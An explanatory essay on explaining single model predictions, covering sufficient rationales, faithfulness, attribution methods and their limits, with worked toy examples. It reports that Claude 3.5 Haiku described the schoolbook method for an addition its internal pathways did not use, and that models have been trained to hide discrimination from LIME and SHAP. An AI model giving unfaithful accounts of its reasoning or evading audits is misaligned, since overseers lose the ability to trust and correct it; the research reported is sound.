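# Small, self-contained and sufficient explanations of a model's prediction

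## What it means to explain one prediction

A machine-learning model turns an input into a prediction. For example, it might classify a review as "positive" or "negative", or a loan application as "approve" or "refuse". Most such models learned their behaviour from data and combine an enormous quantity of numbers to make a prediction, so examining their inner workings does little to help an applicant understand why the bank refused her. Another way to explain the prediction is to pick out a small part of the input, such as a phrase in the review or two entries on the form, and claim that this part is enough for the model to reach the same prediction.

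People want explanations of single predictions for practical reasons. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, discuss models that deny bail or reject loan applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list what people might do with a text in which the decisive words are highlighted. Someone might dispute the decision by objecting that the model ignored something or that the highlighted words should have led to a different decision. A developer might use the highlighting to debug the model, by checking whether it relied on the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer might use it to decide how far to trust the model.

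A feature is one separable part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or an entry on a form, and an input with $p$ features is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$. The model $f$ assigns the input a score $f(x)$, typically the probability of some class. Someone sets a threshold $\tau$, and the decision follows when $f(x) \geq \tau$. For example, if a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted probability of default is 0.25 or above, and the model gives one applicant 0.31, explaining the refusal means explaining why that score is at least 0.25. Carter and colleagues note that any decision can be written this way with a suitable choice of $f$ and $\tau$. "The same prediction" can mean the same score (0.31 again) or any score on the same side of the threshold (0.25 or above), and the second is much easier to satisfy.

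### One prediction, not the whole model

Explaining why the model refused this applicant is different from explaining how it treats applicants in general. In the textbook chapter *Interpretability*, Christoph Molnar uses the word "explanation" only for individual predictions. Researchers call explanations of a single prediction local and accounts of the whole model global, and reading one as the other is risky. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a widely used explanation method called LIME, notes that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. For example, income might be the main factor in most of the lender's decisions, while this refusal was due to an unpaid court judgment.

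Going from explanations of single predictions to an account of the whole model takes extra work. Carter and colleagues extract the decisive features for many inputs and then cluster them to see which patterns recur. The LIME paper proposes showing the user a few explanations that represent the model's behaviour.

Local explanations also differ in when they are produced. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), a survey, divides them into post-hoc explanations, which come after the model has made its prediction, and self-explaining ones, where a single system predicts and explains together. Post-hoc methods suit a model that already exists. The one by Carter and colleagues only requires running the model on altered inputs, so someone who can only query the model could use it. A self-explaining system needs its own training. In the best-known design, a selector picks some of the words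 and a predictor predicts from those words alone.

The advantage of that design is that the predictor never receives the unselected words, so it can't have used them. However, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified before anyone relies on it. Its cautionary example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that governs how much the model draws on each word. Some researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Also, if the bank has already refused people using one model, a self-explaining replacement would explain its own decisions, not the ones those people received.

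### Short, coherent and sufficient

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, called the selected part the rationale and asked that it be "short and coherent, yet sufficient for making the same prediction". Their main example uses beer reviews whose writers also rated each beer's look, smell and other qualities. One reviewer gave a beer five stars for look. The review also covers style, carbonation and aroma, but the rationale for the look rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

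Sufficiency ties the selection to the model. Without it any short phrase would qualify, including one that made no difference to the prediction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) has the strict version: if $X$ is the whole input, $R$ the rationale and $Y$ the label, then

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X),$$

so the rationale predicts every possible label exactly as well as the full text does. Lei and colleagues ask for a little less, that the selected words lead to "nearly the same prediction".

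An explanation has to be short because the whole review is always sufficient for its own prediction, so a method that only had to satisfy the equation could return the entire text. Short explanations are also easier to understand. The LIME paper argues that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every individual weight.

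Coherence means phrases and not a scatter of single words. Both this and shortness have a simple formal version. Let $z_t$ be 1 if word $t$ is in the rationale and 0 if it isn't. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* then imposes two limits:

$$\sum_t z_t \leq s, \qquad \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| \leq c.$$

The sum on the left counts the selected words, and the sum on the right counts how often the selection switches on or off through the text. Selecting the six-word phrase about the beer's colour requires two switches, one at each end. Selecting six words with gaps between them in the middle of the review would require twelve.

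None of the formulas above measures whether a person understands the explanation. Lei and colleagues say they "assume that a short selection is interpretable" and focus on sufficiency under a limit on length. That assumption seems reasonable for beer reviews, since people tend to describe a beer's colour in one place and in ordinary phrases. How well it holds for other inputs is an empirical question.

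### Three meanings of "self-contained"

Lei and colleagues also say that the selected words must suffice "alone", as a substitute for the original text. People often call such a rationale self-contained, a term that covers at least three separate requirements.

One requirement concerns only the model: the features in the explanation should be enough to produce the prediction without the rest of the input. Carter and colleagues test a set of features $S$ by keeping those features at their original values and masking all the others, which means replacing each with a neutral stand-in. The set is a "standalone" pattern if the model's output on this altered input $x_S$ still reaches a threshold $\tau$, that is, if $f(x_S) \geq \tau$. Once the stand-in is chosen, checking this takes one run of the model.

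A rationale can pass that check and still work in a way no reader would guess, because the choice of features can itself encode the prediction. For example, a selector could highlight something near the beginning of the text whenever the review is positive and something near the end whenever it is negative. The predictor could then learn to use the position of the highlight and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, call such cases Trojan explanations. To look for signs of them in existing systems, they trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without any of the words. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing gets 50%, the classifier reached 69% for the system of Lei and colleagues. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the system's predictor uses the pattern,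 but it does mean that nothing prevents it from doing so. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, when the input fully determines the label, a selector can encode the label by selecting at most one feature per input.

A person reading the rationale should also be able to understand it without the rest of the input. Suppose a system selects a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. The predictor needs only the punctuation mark, and it relies on which mark was selected rather than where it appears in the review, but the comma means nothing to a reader. A more realistic example is the number 3 taken from a loan form without the name of the box it came from.

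A standalone pattern in Carter and colleagues' sense is self-contained for the model, but it may not be for a person.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on faithfulness distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

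Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes, for example, how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel pathways. According to the detailed account on the Transformer Circuits Thread, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer (somewhere near 92), another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. That is a convincing explanation of how to add the two numbers, but it doesn't match the pathways the researchers found. The comparison is tentative because Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

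The model wrote that explanation itself, as free text. An explanation made of selected parts of the input can go wrong in the same way, if it contains the words a reader would have chosen instead of the words that moved the score. Conversely, a faithful explanation can give a reason that seems bad to readers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation. If the lender's model refuses people because of their postcode, most people will think that is a terrible reason, but they need to see it in the explanation.

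Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, or whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, as a third quality, separate from these two. A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, but every highlight would be a false account of the model.

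Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies, loses information, and so will differ somewhere from what the model did. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Carter and colleagues do describe their rationales as fully faithful, but they mean only that the rationales point to the information the model uses, not that they summarise its internal operations. The features in a rationale do preserve the model's decision when the rest are masked. It is harder to say whether they are the reason for the decision, as a very simple model shows.

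### A number for every feature, or a subset

Explanations that point to the input take two forms. An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score, which is negative if the feature lowered the score. In the common additive version, the numbers add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, where $b$ is a baseline input that represents "no information". The other form selects a subset of the features. A subset is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all other features are masked. A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

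Both forms of explanation rest on assumptions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method depends on prior choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Anyone who masks the features outside a sufficient subset has to make that same choice.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, invented a toy model to show that the two forms can disagree even when nothing about the model is secret. It scores the sentiment of a film review on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the most positive, by going down a list of rules and stopping at the first that applies:

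- if the text contains "very good", return 0.9;
- otherwise, if it contains "nice", return 0.7;
- otherwise, if it contains "good", return 0.6;
- otherwise, return 0.

The input is "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." The model returns 0.9. Only three words can make any difference, so it is possible to write out what happens for every combination of them, deleting the others:

| Words left in the text | Score |
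|---|---|
| "nice", "very", "good" | 0.9 |
| "very", "good" | 0.9 |
| "nice", "very" | 0.7 |
| "nice", "good" | 0.7 |
| "nice" | 0.7 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "very" | 0 |
| none of them | 0 |

Which words explain the 0.9?

The easy answer is "very" and "good". Together they are enough, neither is enough without the other, and deleting "nice" changes nothing. (This takes "the same prediction" to mean the same score. Camburu and colleagues treat a difference of 0.1 as a real difference in sentiment. If all that mattered was whether the score cleared 0.5, "nice" would do by itself, and so would "good".)

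But deleting "good" from the full review only lowers the score to 0.7, because "nice" is still there. Deleting "nice" as well lowers it to 0. "Very" adds nothing without "good". From these scores, someone could reasonably rank "good" first, "nice" second and "very" last, which is also the order Shapley values, a standard way of computing attributions, give. Camburu and colleagues accept both answers as true explanations of the 0.9 score.

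## Giving every part of the input a number

An attribution gives every feature $i$ a number $\phi_i$. It doesn't select features, so anyone who wants a short explanation has to keep the features with the largest numbers and drop the rest. Sarpong and Commey survey dozens of attribution methods, but five are enough to show how the numbers are computed: the gradient, the removal of one feature at a time, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients.

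### Small changes and single removals

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when one feature moves very slightly and all the others stay as they are:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is the two weights. In a neural network, one backward pass through the layers computes the gradient for every feature, so this method takes the least computation of the five. The entries of the gradient don't sum to anything in particular. A common variant multiplies each entry by the feature's value. For a linear model, these products add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the score of an all-zero input.

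A gradient can be tiny even for a feature that produced the whole score. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, where the gradient is only 0.034.

Removing a feature is a larger change. The method replaces feature $i$ with its baseline value (or deletes it, if it is a word), leaves the others alone, and records how far the score falls:

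$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input without feature $i$. This needs one extra run of the model per feature and no access to its inner workings.

The toy film-review model of Camburu and colleagues is a list of rules, so it has no gradient, but removal can still be used. Deleting "very" or "good" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and deleting "nice" leaves it unchanged, so "very" gets 0.2, "good" gets 0.2 and "nice" gets 0. These add up to 0.4, less than half of the 0.9 score being explained.

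Here the two words with the highest numbers happen to be the sufficient subset, but a small change to the review can break this match. Suppose the review reads "The movie was nice, really nice" and the model returns 0.7. Deleting either "nice" leaves the other, so the score doesn't change and both words get 0. They look as irrelevant as "movie", even though they are the only words that matter to the model. Any method that removes one feature at a time has this problem when evidence is redundant, as it can be in reviews.

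### Fitting a straight line with LIME

LIME gets around this by removing several features at once. It creates many altered versions of the input, each with a different group of features masked, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula, usually a linear one, to the resulting scores. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a version keeps feature $i$ and 0 if it masks it. The formula is

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

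and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x_z$ is the altered input, $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for versions closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on formulas with many terms. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution. Together with the constant $\phi_0$, they sum to the fitted formula's score for the full input, which may differ from the model's score.

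The toy review is small enough to fit by hand. Only three words matter, so there are eight versions. With equal weights and no penalty (a simplification, since LIME normally favours the closer versions), the best fit is

$$g = 0.1 + 0.425\,[\text{good}] + 0.375\,[\text{nice}] + 0.125\,[\text{very}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present. For the full review this gives 1.025 when the model gives 0.9. The errors on the shorter versions are worse. For "nice" and "good" alone the formula predicts 0.9 and for "very good" alone it predicts 0.65, but the model returns 0.7 and 0.9. A linear formula has to give "very" the same value everywhere, and in this model "very" is worth something beside "good" and nothing without it.

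### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. When the formula is applied to a prediction, the features are the members and the score is the earnings. The calculation starts with all features masked and restores them one at a time in some order. Each feature gets credit for the change in score when it is restored. This credit depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

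For the toy review there are six:

| Order in which the words arrive | "good" | "nice" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Dividing the totals by six gives 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very" (rounding the last one down so that the three add up to 0.9). Every row adds up to 0.9, so the averages must too. In general,

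$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $p$ features and $x_S$ keeps the features in $S$ and masks the rest. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The values always sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, where $b$ is the baseline input.

Shapley proved that no other formula has four properties at once:

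- The numbers add up to the total.
- Two features that always make the same difference get the same number.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If one score is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The proof breaks the score into terms, each of which counts only when every member of a particular group is present. In the toy review, these are 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", −0.6 for "nice" and "good" together (because the model doesn't add the two words' scores), 0.3 for "very" and "good" together, and −0.1 for all three. The first three properties require each term to be split equally among the members of its group, and the last one lets us add up each member's shares. "Very" therefore gets 0.3/2 − 0.1/3, or about 0.12.

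Even 20 features give about a million subsets to run the model on, so exact calculation is usually impractical. Programs instead average over a random sample of orders or use shortcuts that suit one kind of model. Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that Shapley values are a special case of LIME's linear fit. With a particular choice of weights $\pi(z)$ and no penalty, the coefficients equal the Shapley values, provided that the formula matches the model exactly on the full input and on the fully masked one. Their method, SHAP, is now among the most widely used.

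### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, move all the features together. The method draws a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, measures the gradient all the way along it, and multiplies the average gradient by the distance that the feature travels:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

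At $\alpha = 0$ the input is the baseline, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $x$. The features' numbers also add up to the total change in score along the line, $f(x) - f(b)$. In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. For the flattening curve $1 - e^{-5x}$, the method gives the feature 0.993, because it includes the steep part of the curve, which the gradient at $x = 1$ does not reflect.

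| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | What the numbers sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one feature, very slightly | all other features, at their values in $x$ | nothing in general |
| Single removal | one feature goes to its baseline | all other features, at their values in $x$ | nothing in general |
| LIME | random groups of features go to their baselines | the form of the fitted formula and its weights | the formula's score for $x$, minus its constant |
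| Shapley values | features return from baseline, in every order | the features that have already returned | $f(x) - f(b)$ |
| Integrated gradients | all features move from $b$ to $x$ at once | the straight line between them | $f(x) - f(b)$ |

Shapley values and integrated gradients have the same total but can divide it very differently. Camburu and colleagues point to an example from the paper that introduced integrated gradients: $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The score is 1. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the first feature is always the smaller one, so the score equals $x_1$ and small changes in $x_2$ don't affect it. Integrated gradients therefore assign 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over both orders of adding the features. The first feature added contributes 0, because the other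 is still 0, and the second contributes 1, so each feature gets 0.5 on average.

Sundararajan and his co-authors regarded the choice between these answers as subjective. But someone who used the integrated gradients to select features would keep $x_1$ and mask $x_2$, and the score would be $\min(1, 0) = 0$. Neither feature is sufficient on its own, even though $x_1$ gets all the credit, so the only sufficient subset contains both.

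Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for $\max(5, 4, 0)$, presented as a story about three people who earn money according to the highest score among them. All the participants answered 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that the paper doesn't report how many participants there were or what instructions they received.

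### Why the highest numbers may not be sufficient

In the toy review, "good" and "nice" have the two highest Shapley values. Keeping only those two words yields 0.7, while keeping only "very" and "good" yields the full 0.9, although "very" has the lowest value of the three. Choosing the two words with the highest values would therefore give the wrong two-word explanation, even though every value is exact.

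This happens because a Shapley value averages over many altered versions of the input, while the sufficient subset concerns only the original. "Nice" gets most of its Shapley value from versions of the review where "very", "good" or both are missing. The real review contains "very good", so the model never reached the rule about "nice".

Looking at the numbers more closely doesn't help, because different models can produce the same ones. In the review with two "nice"s, each gets a Shapley value of 0.35, a clear improvement on the zeros that single removals give. Now imagine a model that returns 0.7 only if "nice" occurs twice and 0 otherwise. The values are again 0.35 and 0.35. For the first model one "nice" is sufficient, and for the second it is worthless without the other. Camburu and colleagues raise the same difficulty with "The movie was good, it was actually nice", where "nice" gets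 0.4 and "good" gets 0.3. From those two numbers nobody can tell whether the model needed both words. (It needed only "nice".)

Averaging can also bring in effects that have nothing to do with the prediction. Another of their toy models scores only the smell of a beer. It attaches each opinion word to the nearest aspect word, so in "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" it attaches "peculiar" to "smell" and returns −0.3. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". The value for "Tastes" is twice as large in magnitude as the value for "peculiar", the word that carries the opinion, because when "Tastes" is missing, "horrible" attaches to "smell" instead and lowers the score to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets credit for preventing a mistake that the model doesn't make on the full review. If the reviewer had written "Tastes amazing", the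 prediction would still be −0.3, but the value of "Tastes" would fall to 0.02 and that of "peculiar" would roughly double to −0.27. The sufficient subset is "peculiar" and "smell" in both cases.

Sufficient subsets can also produce this kind of artefact. A third model scores only taste, and the review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Keeping "Tastes" and the second "amazing" is enough for the top score, because without "smell" the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes". The subset is sufficient but misdescribes what the model did with the full review. The Shapley values are more informative here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. Camburu and colleagues suggest giving people both kinds of explanation, which seems sensible when they have time to read both.

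### Checking that the numbers depend on the model

These toy models are transparent, so anyone can see when an attribution is wrong. With a real network, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance, but we can still test whether the attribution changes when the model does, which is a minimum requirement.

Adebayo and colleagues designed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows an attribution for an image as a picture in which important pixels are bright. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. In some runs they randomized the layers one after another until no trained weights remained, and in others they randomized only a single layer at a time. In the second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could learn no real connection between images and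 classes, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they measured similarity in three ways, including the correlation between the two maps' rankings of pixels.

Some methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much the same whether or not the network had learned anything. Such a map may pick out the edges of the dog in the photo clearly and convince people, but it can't explain why this network predicted "dog". According to Sarpong and Commey, the plain gradient and integrated gradients passed both tests.

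Later experiments in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) gave similar results. Of eight methods tested on images, all those that leave the gradient unmodified responded to random weights. The paper also reports that the result depends on how the weights are randomised, so whether a method passes depends partly on the test's design. Passing also proves little. Shapley values for the toy review would pass, because they would change completely if someone scrambled the rules, but with the original rules they still rank "nice" above "very".

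### Disagreement between methods

In practice, the problem people tend to notice first is that two methods explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues measured this disagreement for six methods on four tasks by correlating the methods' rankings of the features. The median correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

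Sarpong and Commey reply that most of these methods measure different things. They argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share their main settings, such as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. Otherwise it reflects the settings. For instance, with $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients give each feature ½ from a baseline of $(0,0)$, but give $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1 from a baseline of $(1,0)$, and both answers are correct. They suggest that researchers check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the baselines, and measure the error from sampling or approximation before reporting a disagreement.

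This reply explains why the rankings differ, but it leaves a refused loan applicant with two lists and no way to choose between them. On the toy review, single removals rank "very" equal with "good", while Shapley values rank it last, even though both calculations delete words in the same way and neither contains an error. To choose, the applicant would have to know whether she wants to learn what would have happened without one entry on her form, or how much each entry contributes on average across many altered forms. She can't rely on either list to find out which entries were enough for the refusal.

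Attributions also vary between models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* describes networks trained to classify heart recordings, using the same data but different random starting points. All of them were accurate, yet the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, it was 0.57. This undermines the use of one network's map to learn which parts of a heartbeat indicate disease. The attribution method isn't necessarily at fault, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case their maps should differ.

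*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a version of this for strongly correlated features, such as an applicant's income and her ratio of debt to income. Retraining can produce one good model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. No single ranking of the two is accurate for both models, so a ranking that always matches its model has to change with retraining, and a stable ranking has to leave them tied. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of 25 or more models.

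That work, though, concerns feature importance across a whole dataset rather than in one prediction. An average over 25 models also wouldn't help the applicant much, because the decision to refuse her came from only one of them.

### What people wrongly infer from the numbers

*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the thing a model predicts but still help the model predict it. Suppose a model estimates the weight of some goods from the weight of the full container and the weight of the container when empty. If heavy containers are no more likely to hold heavy goods, the empty weight alone gives no information about the goods, but the model still needs to subtract it from the full weight. Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give such a variable credit, so credit from these methods doesn't show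 that an input is associated with the thing being predicted.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose. Such credit would mislead a doctor looking for signs of a disease. But the model does use the empty weight, and its estimate would be wrong without it, so crediting it is correct as an account of the model. The empty weight would also belong in a sufficient subset.

These explanations can also be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey summarise work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, who made barely visible changes to images that drastically altered the gradient-based map but left the prediction almost the same. Slack and colleagues attacked LIME and SHAP, which run the model on artificial inputs with masked features that often look unlike any real case. They trained models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations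 did not reveal the discrimination, and a lender could hide discrimination in the same way.

The most general negative result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method with two properties. The method must be complete, so that its numbers add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It must also be linear, so that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution of its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that the two can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

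The theorem is about using an attribution to predict how the model would respond if a feature changed. Say an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her chance of approval. She looks at the attribution for income and decides by any rule she likes. Let the specificity be the probability, in the worst case, that she is right when the answer is "raise", and the sensitivity the same for "lower". Then

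$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline income is 0 and the applicant's is 1, and the model gives the baseline a score of 0 and the applicant a score of 0.5. Since the numbers must add up to the difference between the scores, income gets 0.5 whatever the model does in between. The model could rise steadily, as $f(x) = 0.5x$ does, so that more income would raise her score. It could also climb to 0.75 at $x = 0.5$ and then decline to 0.5 at $x = 1$, so that more income would lower her score, and the attribution would be the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with many features, too, one can fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, choose any attribution, and find a model that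 has both by bending it somewhere between her and the baseline.

This requires a sufficiently flexible model. The attributions are fine for linear models, and the plain gradient gives the right answer for very small changes to the input. The proof also assumes features that vary continuously, like income. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a feature that records whether a word is present has only two.

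A guarantee for every possible model is also a strict requirement, and attributions might be more reliable for the models people train. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, some of tables and some of images, and computed attributions for 20 test examples. For ground truth, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the network's output changed. They then checked whether the attribution could show which direction of change raised the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images.

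This shows that people use Shapley values for the wrong questions, not that the values are inaccurate. Sarpong and Commey would agree, since they list "increasing feature $i$ by one unit would change the prediction by $\phi_i$" among the claims that no standard attribution supports without strong extra assumptions. They recommend that researchers report a checklist of ten items with any attribution, including the baseline, the sampling error and the result of a sanity check. The checklist would make misuse easier to spot, but a lender's customer is unlikely to read it.

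Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what the question is and then run the model on the inputs that answer it. If the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, we can raise the income on her form and look at the score. We can test sufficiency the same way, since one run on "good" and "nice" alone shows that they fall short of 0.9, without any attribution.

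## What "sufficient" means once the rest of the input is taken away

The toy review model can run on "good" and "nice" alone because its rules depend only on which words are present. Most models need a value for every feature, such as a number for every box on a lender's form or a brightness for every pixel in an image. Anyone testing a subset of the features therefore has to fill in the other values, and whether the subset is sufficient depends on what they choose.

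### Four definitions

Let $S$ be the subset, $x$ the original input and $z$ some other input. The mixed input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. Let $d(x)$ be the model's decision, such as "approve". Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort existing methods by what $z$ may be. Their categories give four definitions of a sufficient subset:

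- The other features take the values of a fixed baseline $b$, and $d(x_S; b_{\bar S}) = d(x)$.
- The other features take random values from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the decision stays the same with probability at least $\delta$: $\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(d(z) = d(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr) \geq \delta$.
- The other features may take any values, and $d(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = d(x)$ for every $z$.
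- The other features may take any values close to the original ones, so the same equation has to hold only for those $z$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

The any-value version is the strictest, because a subset that satisfies it also satisfies the other three, whatever the baseline, distribution or distance. It has several names: "sufficient reason", "abductive explanation" and, borrowed from Boolean logic, "prime implicant". *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal subset that satisfies this version, whereas some authors call any subset that satisfies it a sufficient reason, minimal or not.

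### One model, several answers

Suppose a model approves an applicant if at least two of three yes/no features are 1, and all three are 1 for a particular applicant. How many of those features are enough for the approval?

| What happens to the other features | Features needed |
|---|---|
| They may take any value | two |
| Baseline (1, 1, 1) | none |
| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | two |
| Independent fair coin flips, $\delta = 0.75$ | one |
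| Random, but features 1 and 2 always agree | one (feature 1 or 2) |
| At most one of them may change | none |

If the other features may take any value, feature 1 alone isn't enough to guarantee approval, because the other two could both be 0. Any two features are enough. If masked features are instead set to a baseline of all 1s, masking changes nothing, so even the empty set is enough.

If fair coin flips set the unfixed features, fixing feature 1 leaves four equally likely combinations of the other two. The model refuses only when both are 0, so it still approves with probability 0.75. With nothing fixed, it approves with probability 0.5. One feature is therefore the minimum if the required probability $\delta$ is above 0.5 and at most 0.75, while $\delta = 0.76$ would require two. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) defines sufficiency by this kind of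 counting, with $\delta$ as the required fraction of possible completions that receive the same classification.

If features 1 and 2 always agree in the data, fixing feature 1 at 1 also fixes feature 2 at 1, so approval is certain. If their shared value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and feature 3 is independent of it, fixing only feature 3 leaves the probability of approval at 0.5, the same as fixing nothing.

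The last two random cases differ only in the distribution. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes independent distributions, which treat the features as unrelated, from empirical ones, which come from a fixed dataset and can preserve the relationships in it. Independent draws can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Conditioning on the data avoids this, but it can also make a feature sufficient even though the model doesn't use it. If a model used only feature 2, feature 1 would still be sufficient, because it reveals the value of feature 2. That is fine for predicting the decision but misleading about what the decision was based on. In a small dataset, the applicant may also be the only person with her combination of age and postcode, which makes those two features trivially sufficient.

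With random values, adding a feature can also make a subset worse. Suppose the form is (1, 1, 0), which the model still approves. Fixing feature 1 alone gives a 0.75 probability of approval. Fixing features 1 and 3 gives only 0.5, because feature 3's value of 0 counts against approval and the outcome then depends only on feature 2. This can't happen in the any-value version, where a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added.

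### Choosing a baseline

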